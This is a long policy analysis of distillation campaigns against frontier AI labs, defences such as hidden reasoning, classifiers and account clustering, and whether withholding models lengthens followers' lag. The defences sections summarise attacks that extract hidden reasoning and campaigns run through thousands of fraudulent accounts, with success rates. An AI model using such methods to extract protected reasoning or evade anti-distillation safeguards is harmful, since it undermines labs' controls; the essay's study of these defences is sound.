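Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A follower can evidently start learning from a model within a day of its release.

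Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that a campaign against OpenAI began on 1 July and involved 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI said people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but published no evidence. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment and printed no reply. DeepSeek's denial in *Nature* covers only OpenAI's reasoning examples and R1, so it doesn't address Anthropic's accusation.

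The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company learned, since an exchange can be a single line or a long program. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of that would be orders of magnitude more than the examples DeepSeek used for the imitation stage of R1's training, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens.

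A third of the total is about 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set, but splitting the total evenly among the labs is misleading. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax collected roughly 120 to 325 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than R1's set. The evidence for copying on a huge scale is therefore strong for MiniMax and Alibaba and much weaker for DeepSeek, at least on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other labs.

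### How much did it help them?

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies that distill on this scale develop models significantly faster and more cheaply. It is hard to say how much faster. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outside analysts don't have the base model, the distilled data or the company's other training data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

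Benchmark scores can't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. We would expect this pattern if Chinese companies had copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but also if they had concentrated their limited chips on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS relies instead on the companies' behaviour. It argues that they compete fiercely with one another and have put a lot of effort into these campaigns, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns weren't helping. CNAS adds that a Fudan University researcher has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and that China has few counterparts to the American businesses that sell expert-written training data. This is decent evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but it costs so little compared with training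 a frontier model that a company would do it even if it saved only a few weeks.

Sceptics think the American labs exaggerate. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) calls the campaign against distillation "regulatory capture", because the policies Anthropic recommends would hurt its competitors. He complains that Anthropic has shared very little technical evidence, and argues that if its models are as powerful as it says, it should be able to secure its own API. Lambert has an interest too, since he builds open models and depends on a healthy supply of them.

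Distillation is also common outside China. *The distillation panic*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects AI, says that Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Allen Institute distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he first answered that AI companies generally distill. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as any systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs to improve another model, which would include distillation by an American rival. CNAS counts distillation as adversarial only when it benefits a foreign adversary.

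Even well-funded companies with their own researchers seem to find distillation worthwhile, so the fact that everyone does it doesn't show that it helps little. Lambert's argument is stronger against the proposed policies than against the claim that distillation works.

 The gain is probably large for small models and for particular skills, as in DeepSeek's test, and unknown for models near the frontier.

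### What hiding the reasoning achieves

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a test of how much OpenAI's hidden reasoning helps a student model learn. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the details in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). A model of Astra's class did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI then trained one copy of a student model on the summaries of its reasoning that customers see, and another copy on the full reasoning. Both copies later got a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI scored them on two tests of hacking skill, letting them reason for as long as the tests permitted.

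| Test and stage of training | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after imitation only | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after imitation only | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full reasoning clearly helped. But reinforcement learning raised the scores of the student trained on summaries by more than full reasoning would have, so a follower with enough chips can make up for much of what a lab hides. When OpenAI limited the students to about 16,000 tokens, the one trained on summaries even did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Both students learned from a teacher, so the experiment doesn't measure how far ahead either was of a student without one.

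Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that some defences look effective just after distillation but fail once the student trains further. Tests of a defence should therefore include that extra training, as OpenAI's did.

A lab can also change the reasoning it shows. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to choose the teacher's words so that its answers stay accurate but its reasoning makes poor training material. A speaker reported in a talk on the paper that the students' accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% while the teacher's stayed at 80%. The teacher's reasoning about school mathematics sometimes contained irrelevant computer code, which might bother paying customers.

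### How well do the other defences work?

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and uses classifiers to check what customers send and what the models return. It tested these defences with AI attackers that could adapt to the model's responses. Attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

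An attacker would presumably choose whichever kind of attack works better. That attacker needed about two attempts for each success before the changes and now needs about 110. This is a large improvement, though OpenAI measured it against its own attackers, and real ones may be better or worse.

Labs also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts can be suspicious even when each one, such as a request for help with data analysis, looks ordinary. According to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares warning signs with other AI companies. Labs are checking identities more carefully too. Anthropic has tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most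 often came through those programmes.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with roughly 12 to 33 billion tokens, still two to five times the size of R1's set of examples, while a 99% cut would have left it with about 1 to 3 billion, less than R1's set.

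Better defences at one lab may lead distillers to target another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays reports that the two companies turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. The reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and no public technical evidence confirms them. If they are right, followers can learn from whichever leading lab has the weakest defences. CNAS says that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distill the resulting model.

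Regional bans and the law have done less to stop distillation. All the campaigns Anthropic describes happened despite its ban on selling Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the American labs regard this kind of distillation as a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a contractual violation. A lab is unlikely to achieve much by suing a company in China for breach of contract. LawAI argues that distillation isn't theft of a model, because the distiller never gets the weights or code, and that copyright doesn't cover it either.

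New laws could discourage distillation. In April 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers, and OpenAI supports sanctions. Lambert thinks the measures Anthropic wants would effectively ban nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States. The developers of those models would lose American users under such a ban, but it would not make the models less capable.

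It is too early to see the effect of the new defences on the open-weight lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available to customers on 23 October, 11 days after Anthropic's announcement and almost a month before OpenAI's, so Moonshot must have done most of the training before either announcement. Models released in 2027 will be a better test. If they lag further behind while followers' supply of chips stays about the same, distillation was probably helping followers a lot.

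### Restricting some uses and some customers

A lab can also sell a model but block it from helping with frontier AI research, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the model's guardrails, buried in a 319-page safety document, had angered AI researchers within days of the release. That guardrail was probably the block on research help, since it affects their work most. Anthropic apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

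This kind of filter keeps followers from using the model as a research assistant but does much less to prevent distillation. A follower can learn a lot from a model's answers to ordinary programming or math questions, which the filter doesn't target. The filter also can't easily distinguish a competitor from a university student, because both may ask how to make the same training code run faster.

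OpenAI has similar limits. Since 20 November, its customers may not use its models to write, grade or filter training data for an AI that would replace OpenAI's own. The rule also applies to people who do this work for someone else. Projects like Olmo may have to stop using OpenAI's models, depending on how strictly the company interprets the rule.

A lab can cut off a rival, as OpenAI did in November 2026 to Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool. This works well against a company that uses its own name but badly against one that hides behind thousands of accounts. The rival's customers also lose a model they had chosen.

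### What would full withholding add?

The table shows what a distiller could still get from a new model under each kind of limit, assuming the limit works as intended.

| Limit | Full reasoning | Answers | Grading and filtering of data | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | A way to follow the model's work |
| Refusal of AI research | Yes, unless also hidden | Yes, on other subjects | Partly | Help with AI research |
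| Cutting off one rival | Not for that rival | Not for that rival | Not for that rival | The model inside the rival's product |
| Internal-only deployment | No | No | No | The whole model |

Withholding a model would therefore mainly deprive followers of its answers and of a good grader. These may help them more than the small amount of reasoning that still leaks, especially for long tasks, where a strong grader is hard to replace. A lab that withholds a model also doesn't have to detect an attack in time to stop it. OpenAI took four weeks to stop the July campaign, and it can't take back what the distillers had collected by then.

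Outsiders can get into a limited release. Lambert notes that members of a Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview when only selected partners were supposed to have it. He argues that if Anthropic's models have a truly dangerous capability, the only coherent choice is to keep it out of any API that people can query directly. Lambert is defending open models, but his argument would also justify internal-only deployment.

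Existing defences already have drawbacks for honest customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to see where an agent went wrong. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign of trouble, so without it an agent may do more damage before anyone steps in. OpenAI's newest models also discard earlier reasoning if a developer's software changes the start of a conversation. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse.

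Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, though it charges for blocked ones. OpenAI gives no comparable figure. Even so, customers would lose far more if a lab withheld its model entirely. If the defences stop 99% of copying, a lab that withheld its model would turn away every customer to prevent the remaining 1% and to keep followers from learning from ordinary answers.

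## What happens to the lag once AI does much of the research?

Followers can copy a released model's answers and also use it to do research, as SenseTime and Z.ai did with Claude. As AI does more of the research, a lab that keeps its best model in-house denies its followers more help with research. A simple model of two developers shows how far apart they could end up, and why the lag in months can shrink while the capability gap grows.

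### Months behind and progress behind

A progress-month is the progress a lab makes in one month without AI help. If a leader and a follower have both been moving at a speed of 1 (one progress-month per month) and the follower is 6 progress-months behind, it is also six calendar months behind, because the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago.

Then the leader trains a model that triples its speed. If it withholds the model, the follower has to use weaker assistants and moves at 1.5. If it releases the model, suppose the follower also moves at 3. In the table, "gap" is the distance between them in progress-months, and "lag" is how many calendar months ago the leader was where the follower is now, counting the leader's in-house models.

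| Months since the new model | Leader never releases it | Leader releases it after 6 months | Leader releases it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gap 6, lag 6 | Gap 6, lag 6 | Gap 6, lag 6 |
| 2 | Gap 9, lag 5 | Gap 9, lag 5 | Gap 6, lag 2 |
| 4 | Gap 12, lag 4 | Gap 12, lag 4 | Gap 6, lag 2 |
| 6 | Gap 15, lag 5 | Gap 15, lag 5 | Gap 6, lag 2 |
| 12 | Gap 24, lag 8 | Gap 15, lag 5 | Gap 6, lag 2 |

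If the leader never releases, it advances 36 progress-months in 12 months. The follower advances 18, from 6 behind the leader's starting point to 12 beyond it, so the gap is 24 progress-months. The leader passed the follower's current position in month 4, so the lag is eight months.

The lag first falls to four months. Until month 4, the follower is repeating progress that the leader made at its old speed of 1, so the follower's speed of 1.5 shortens the lag. After that, it is repeating progress that the leader made at a speed of 3, and the lag grows by half a month every month. Someone who watched only the lag for the first four months would think the follower was catching up, even though the gap in capability had doubled.

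The lag also falls from six months to two when the leader releases the model at once, and here too the follower gets no closer in capability. The lag is shorter because the leader now does in two months what used to take six. A short lag during a takeoff can therefore just reflect faster progress by everyone.

The time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level can also differ from the lag. At month 12 of the first case, the follower needs another 16 months at its own speed, which is twice the lag.

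### The equations and what they leave out

Write G₀ for the starting gap, m(L) and m(F) for the speeds of the leader and the follower, and t for the months since the new model. While the speeds stay the same, the gap is:

**G(t) = G₀ + (m(L) − m(F)) · t**

The follower reaches the leader's starting level after G₀ / m(F) months. Until then:

**lag(t) = G₀ − (m(F) − 1) · t**

From then on:

**lag(t) = G(t) / m(L)**

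If the leader releases the model after w months and the follower then matches its speed, the gap stops growing. With w = 6 it settles at 6 + 1.5 × 6 = 15, and the lag at 15 / 3 = 5. Compared with releasing the model at once, withholding it for w months adds this much to the lag in the end:

**extra lag = w · (1 − m(F) / m(L))**

Six months of withholding adds three months to the lag, and a year adds six. Withholding can't add more months to the lag in this way than it lasts. The capability gap has no such limit, because it grows with the difference between the speeds rather than their ratio.

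The equations' most important omission is that the follower's own models improve. In the example, the follower reaches the leader's starting level in month 4. If a model that good triples the follower's speed too, the gap stops growing at 12 and the lag stays at four months. Even a follower with no AI help until it built such a model would then repeat the leader's path with a constant lag of six months, and the gap would settle at 18.

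That holds even if the leader's speed keeps rising. As long as a developer's speed depends only on how good its own models are, a follower makes the same progress after the same delay, however wide the gap in capability becomes. The lag can reach eight months and keep growing only if something else slows the follower, such as a shortage of chips or losing what it used to learn from released models.

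The equations also leave out distillation, which directly raises a follower's level rather than its speed of progress. They omit the work of preparing a release, which might slow the leader. They also represent progress as a single quantity, although a model may speed up coding far more than it speeds up decisions about what to code.

### How much do current models speed up research?

A speed of 3 is above most current estimates. The leader in *AI 2027* passes that speed in the spring of 2027. Anthropic's staff guessed in March 2026 that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but staff productivity is not the same as the speed of the whole lab.

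Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought the staff's estimates were probably far too high. In April, in Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed 1.55, with low confidence. His figure is how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. This can be much lower than the answer to a more natural question, how much longer this week's tasks would take without AI, because people give AI a lot of low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. It also differs from how many more people the company would need to hire, since four people rarely get as much done as one person with four times as many hours.

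To get from researchers to the whole lab, Greenblatt uses a rough formula:

**algorithmic progress = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45**

He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. If the supply of chips for experiments doesn't change, this gives:

**overall speed = ⅔ · (researchers' speed)^0.55 + ⅓**

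| Researchers' speed | Where the figure comes from | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.2 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | What Greenblatt thinks doubling progress requires | 2.0 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff on the best internal model, October | 2.9 |

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. If researchers work four times as fast, the overall speed is 1.3 times the original with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.55, and 2.1 times with 0.7.

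*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the figure of 12 is the average from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before and that AI explains about 80% of the acceleration, which implies a progress multiplier of roughly 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would then be working 3.7 times as fast, about a third of the speedup they reported in the polls. The staff's guess for Mythos Preview was also two to three times Greenblatt's. If his formula is right, staff may exaggerate by a fairly steady factor.

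Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, defends something closer to the staff's number. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she reasons that if AI doubles the pace of overall progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, because training runs are growing no faster than before. She gives researchers and chips equal weight, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, the square of the algorithmic speedup. She raises her guess to about ten times because discoveries get harder as the lab makes the easy ones. Much of her disagreement with the lower figure comes from this last step and from her assumption that AI fully doubles the pace of progress.

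The estimate of two is uncertain. Brinsa reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about as well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

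METR's judgment also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't fully check it. But Anthropic's position has moved closer to METR's. In April the company said that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. By November, Cotra writes, it had said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

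The weaker part of METR's estimate is the share of Anthropic's acceleration it attributes to AI. METR confidently rules out faster growth in training runs as the cause, but labs also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments, and that counting these chips brings AI's share below 50%. If he's right, AI made Anthropic at most about 1.3 times as fast.

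### Choosing better experiments

A model can also save chips by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks. The model under test described experiments in words, and a second model, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single Nvidia chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, worked with the same coding model and limits. The best human attempt at each task was the standard.

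Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach an equally good result. The interval around the 2.3 estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

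If Opus 5.5 could direct a lab's experiments this well, the effect would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for those experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress would then be about 1.45 times as fast. A real lab would probably gain less, because the tasks have clear scores and run on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by about half.

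None of the 540 categorized model submissions contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent any either, so this result shows more about the tasks than about how people and models differ.

Anthropic sells Opus 5.5, so followers can use this skill too. But if the trend continues, a model six months newer will be four times as efficient, and a follower limited to the older one will lose correspondingly more.

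### What an older assistant costs a follower

The benefit of withholding a model depends less on the lab's total speed-up from AI than on how much more that model speeds up research than the best one followers can get. By Greenblatt's guesses, this difference was small for Mythos Preview. Shortly before Anthropic announced it, he wrote in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. After the announcement, he put Anthropic's figure at 1.75. Going by these rough estimates, followers without Mythos Preview missed a gain of perhaps 10% in engineering speed.

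METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a larger difference between two Claude models. In this pilot, people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

Putting 1.8 into Greenblatt's formula gives a lab with the newer model an overall speed about 1.25 to 1.4 times that of a lab with the older model, depending on how fast the lab with the older model already is. Withholding a model for a year would then add about two and a half to three and a half months to the lag, compared with six in the worked example. The task suited AI well, which biases this estimate upward. But after a year of withholding, followers' assistants might be much more than four months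 out of date, which would bias it downward.

A follower with the same model may also move more slowly than the leader if it can't make full use of it. Suppose a released model makes researchers four times as fast at both companies, and the leader quadruples its chips for experiments to match. By Greenblatt's formula, the leader moves at a speed of 3, while a follower that can't get more chips moves at about 1.8, so its lag grows even though it has the model. If withholding the model would slow the follower only to 1.5, withholding it for a year would add about one month to the lag.

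Labs can also run far more copies of a model than most customers can pay for. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that labs have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The gap between labs and a well-funded follower would be much smaller.

### Do followers catch up when ideas get harder to find?

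The main reason to doubt that the lead will grow is that the leader runs out of easy discoveries first. Suppose each progress-month makes the next one 5% harder. At a speed of 1, a lab has to increase its research effort 1.8-fold a year to keep that speed. At a speed of 3, it needs a 5.8-fold increase, because it meets a year's worth of new difficulty every four months. A follower at 1.5 needs only a 2.4-fold increase. The 5% is invented, but the leader is at a disadvantage at any positive rate.

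Before AI helped much, labs kept up their pace of progress by hiring people and buying chips. Cotra points out that hiring can't suddenly triple, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. If a model gave a large one-time boost and then stopped improving, the leader's lead would stop growing.

When the leader slows down, the lag can keep growing for a long time even as the gap shrinks. If the leader in the earlier example, which never releases its model, slows from a speed of 3 to 1 after month 12 while the follower continues at 1.5, the gap narrows from 24 progress-months to 16 by month 28. Over the same period, the lag doubles from 8 months to 16, because the follower is making the same progress that the leader made at a speed of 3, but at half that speed. The lag starts to fall only after that, and the follower catches up in month 60.

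There is little sign of such a slowdown so far. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The finding is reasonable evidence about 2027 but weak evidence about later years.

TasteVal gives some support to the objection. The efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a result that someone else has already reached, has been doubling every three months. This is close to what a follower has to do. A leader cares more about how far a model can get in the time allowed, which determines the quality of its final result. That quality has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI may therefore be better at helping followers catch up than at helping leaders pull away, at least on tasks like these.

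Whether AI progress could sustain itself without more people or chips depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Jaffe and Sherburn apply an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15% to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. From the speed-ups that labs had reported, Cunningham and colleagues estimated an increase of only about 9%, which is too little for AI progress to sustain itself. Their estimate left out the gains from choosing better experiments, which on TasteVal make experiments about 15% more productive per ECI point. How much this adds to research effort depends on the share of its research budget that a lab spends on experiments that AI directs.

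With that included, progress sustains itself for most plausible values if AI does all the research. If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Labs still employ many researchers and spend heavily on experiments, so they are probably below the threshold for self-sustaining progress now. A leader below that threshold can still move faster than its followers for years if it keeps adding chips, but its advantage doesn't reinforce itself.

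### When would the lead last?

Withholding gives a lasting lead if the follower stays slower even after building a model as good as the one that sped up the leader, and if the leader doesn't run into much harder problems. If either condition fails, the lead stops growing or eventually shrinks, though in the example above it did not shrink until four years after the slowdown.

Withholding makes almost no difference if the best model on sale is nearly as useful for research as the withheld one. This could happen if a rival sells something similar or if the new model improves mainly at things researchers don't need. The lab would also gain less if a law kept its own researchers from using a new model for a while. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

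| Effect of withholding | What the follower does | What the leader does | What measurements would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting lead | Stays slow after matching the leader's earlier model | Keeps its speed or accelerates | Gap in ECI points and lag both grow |
| Temporary lead | Speeds up once its own models are good enough | Keeps its speed | Gap and lag grow, then level off |
| Temporary lead | Keeps its speed | Slows below the follower | Gap shrinks while the lag may still grow |
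| Almost none | Moves nearly as fast with public models | Gains little from the withheld model | People do equally well with either model in a randomised test |

The most useful measurement would be to repeat METR's pilot inside a lab, comparing the lab's best unreleased model with the best model on sale. That would directly estimate how much researchers at other companies lose by not having the unreleased model. METR's pilot compared two public models, and in its assessment of Anthropic, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased ones. The tasks would need to be longer and messier than speeding up a script, because a withheld model might matter most where success is hard to score.

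Measuring the leader's speed requires in-house records. METR dated Anthropic's models by the day most employees could use them, which puts unreleased and released models on the same timeline. According to Mowshowitz, including the unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks one could still have argued from the public models alone that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

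Followers that publish their weights are easier to measure. Researchers can run a test like TasteVal on each new open-weight model and see whether its skill at research keeps pace with its general ability. They can also check whether followers speed up at the same level as the leader did. Epoch AI has compared seven kinds of growth curve, from a straight line to an exponential, to distinguish steady progress from acceleration. The same comparison would work for open-weight models alone. A few months of data won't be enough, since a temporary jump and a lasting increase in speed look alike at first.

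These tests are also becoming less informative as models outgrow them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even public models' AI research abilities are getting harder to measure.

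## Does competition between closed labs force them to release?

A lab gains little by withholding a model if a rival sells one that is just as good. Customers go to the rival, and followers copy the rival's model or use it for their own research. Competition may therefore push labs to sell their best models even when each would rather keep its own in-house.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs finish equally good models at the same time, and each must choose whether to sell its new model or withhold it. Both can keep selling their older models. The table shows what each lab gains, in invented units.

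| | Lab B sells | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A sells | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 8, B gets 3 |
| Lab A withholds | A gets 3, B gets 8 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If both labs sell their newest models, they split a market worth 10. If only one sells, it earns 8. The other earns 2 from its older model, plus 1 from the extra research it can do with chips and staff that aren't serving customers. If both withhold, each earns 3 from its older model, 1 from the extra research and 3 more because followers have nothing new to learn from. Neither lab gets that last 3 if the other sells.

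Lab A does better by selling, whether Lab B sells or withholds. Its payoff is 5 instead of 3 if B sells, and 8 instead of 7 if B withholds. B faces the same payoffs, so both sell and get 5 each, although they would get 7 each if both withheld. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A lab that is clearly ahead is in the right-hand column, because its rival has no equal model to sell. Withholding then lowers its payoff by 1 instead of 2. The leader would withhold if the extra research were worth more than 2, and even a lab with an equal rival would withhold if it were worth more than 3. The dilemma also disappears if holding followers back is worth more than 4 to each lab. Each would then prefer to withhold if the other withheld, and to sell if the other sold.

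Outsiders can't observe any of these values. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models a leading lab's decision to release, therefore uses a range of figures for the cost of delay.

### The least restrictive lab

A follower that needs to learn from a released model can start as soon as any lab sells one at the right level:

**follower's start = the earliest, across all labs, of (date the lab has the model + time it holds the model back)**

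Suppose Lab A's staff get a model in January. Lab B has an equal model in March and sells it in April. If A withholds its model for a year, followers can start learning from B's model in April, three months later than if A had sold its own in January. The other nine months of withholding don't slow them.

For followers like these, the open-weight lag depends on the least restrictive lab near the frontier. Withholding models lengthens the lag substantially only if one lab is clearly ahead or all the labs near the frontier withhold theirs together. A lab can also be the least restrictive because its defences against copying are weak, as distillers' moves from one lab to another suggest.

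The argument is weaker when the labs' models have different strengths. If the models of A and B do equally well on general tests but A's is much better at AI research, followers who learn from B's model still miss A's extra skill at AI research.

### Did delays shorten as the labs drew level?

By 2025 the leading labs were very close in capability. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index for only 16 days before OpenAI's o3 passed it on 16 April, and the difference between their scores was within the margin of error.

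Labs were also releasing models more often. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 67 major releases by seven developers from March 2023 to mid-July 2026 and measured the average number of days between them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

The figures in the top row fell partly because more companies entered the race, but Anthropic and OpenAI each sped up too. Google's interval grew in 2026. Segreto counts no frontier language model releases from Meta in the 15 months after April 2025.

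These intervals don't measure how long labs held their models back. A lab could release a model every month after keeping each one in-house for six months. Segreto also points out that labs used to save their improvements for an annual flagship and now ship smaller upgrades, a change they can make only once. The figures show that labs compete hard for customers, but the figures are weak evidence that labs withhold less.

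The time outside testers get is more closely related to the delay. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in summer 2025 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The testers were doing different jobs, so these figures only hint at a trend, but they fit Buck's view that OpenAI can probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4.

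### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

When DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, OpenAI had announced two newer models, o3 and o3-mini, but had released neither. A week later its chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and promised to "pull up some releases". On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, its first reasoning model available to free users. R1 already showed users its full reasoning, and in February OpenAI began showing them more of o3-mini's.

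The release date of o3-mini hardly moved, since Altman had said in December that it would come out around the end of January. OpenAI released the full o3 in April, almost four months after announcing it. R1 had matched o1 but not o3, so it put much more pressure on the products OpenAI was already selling than on the better model the company was holding back.

The releases of autumn 2026 fit the same pattern. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by October and Fable 5.2 by November, the month OpenAI updated Astra. Google was selling Gemini 4 by late October, and Meta introduced Muse Wonder that month. Elon Musk admitted in November that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was not as good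 as Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

Yet in late November both Anthropic and OpenAI still had stronger models in-house than they had released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", which leaves open the possibility that OpenAI had a better one it hadn't broadly deployed. To compete for customers, a lab only has to match what its rivals sell. If every leading lab's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, that competition gives none of them a strong reason to close the gap.

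### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both account for competition. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

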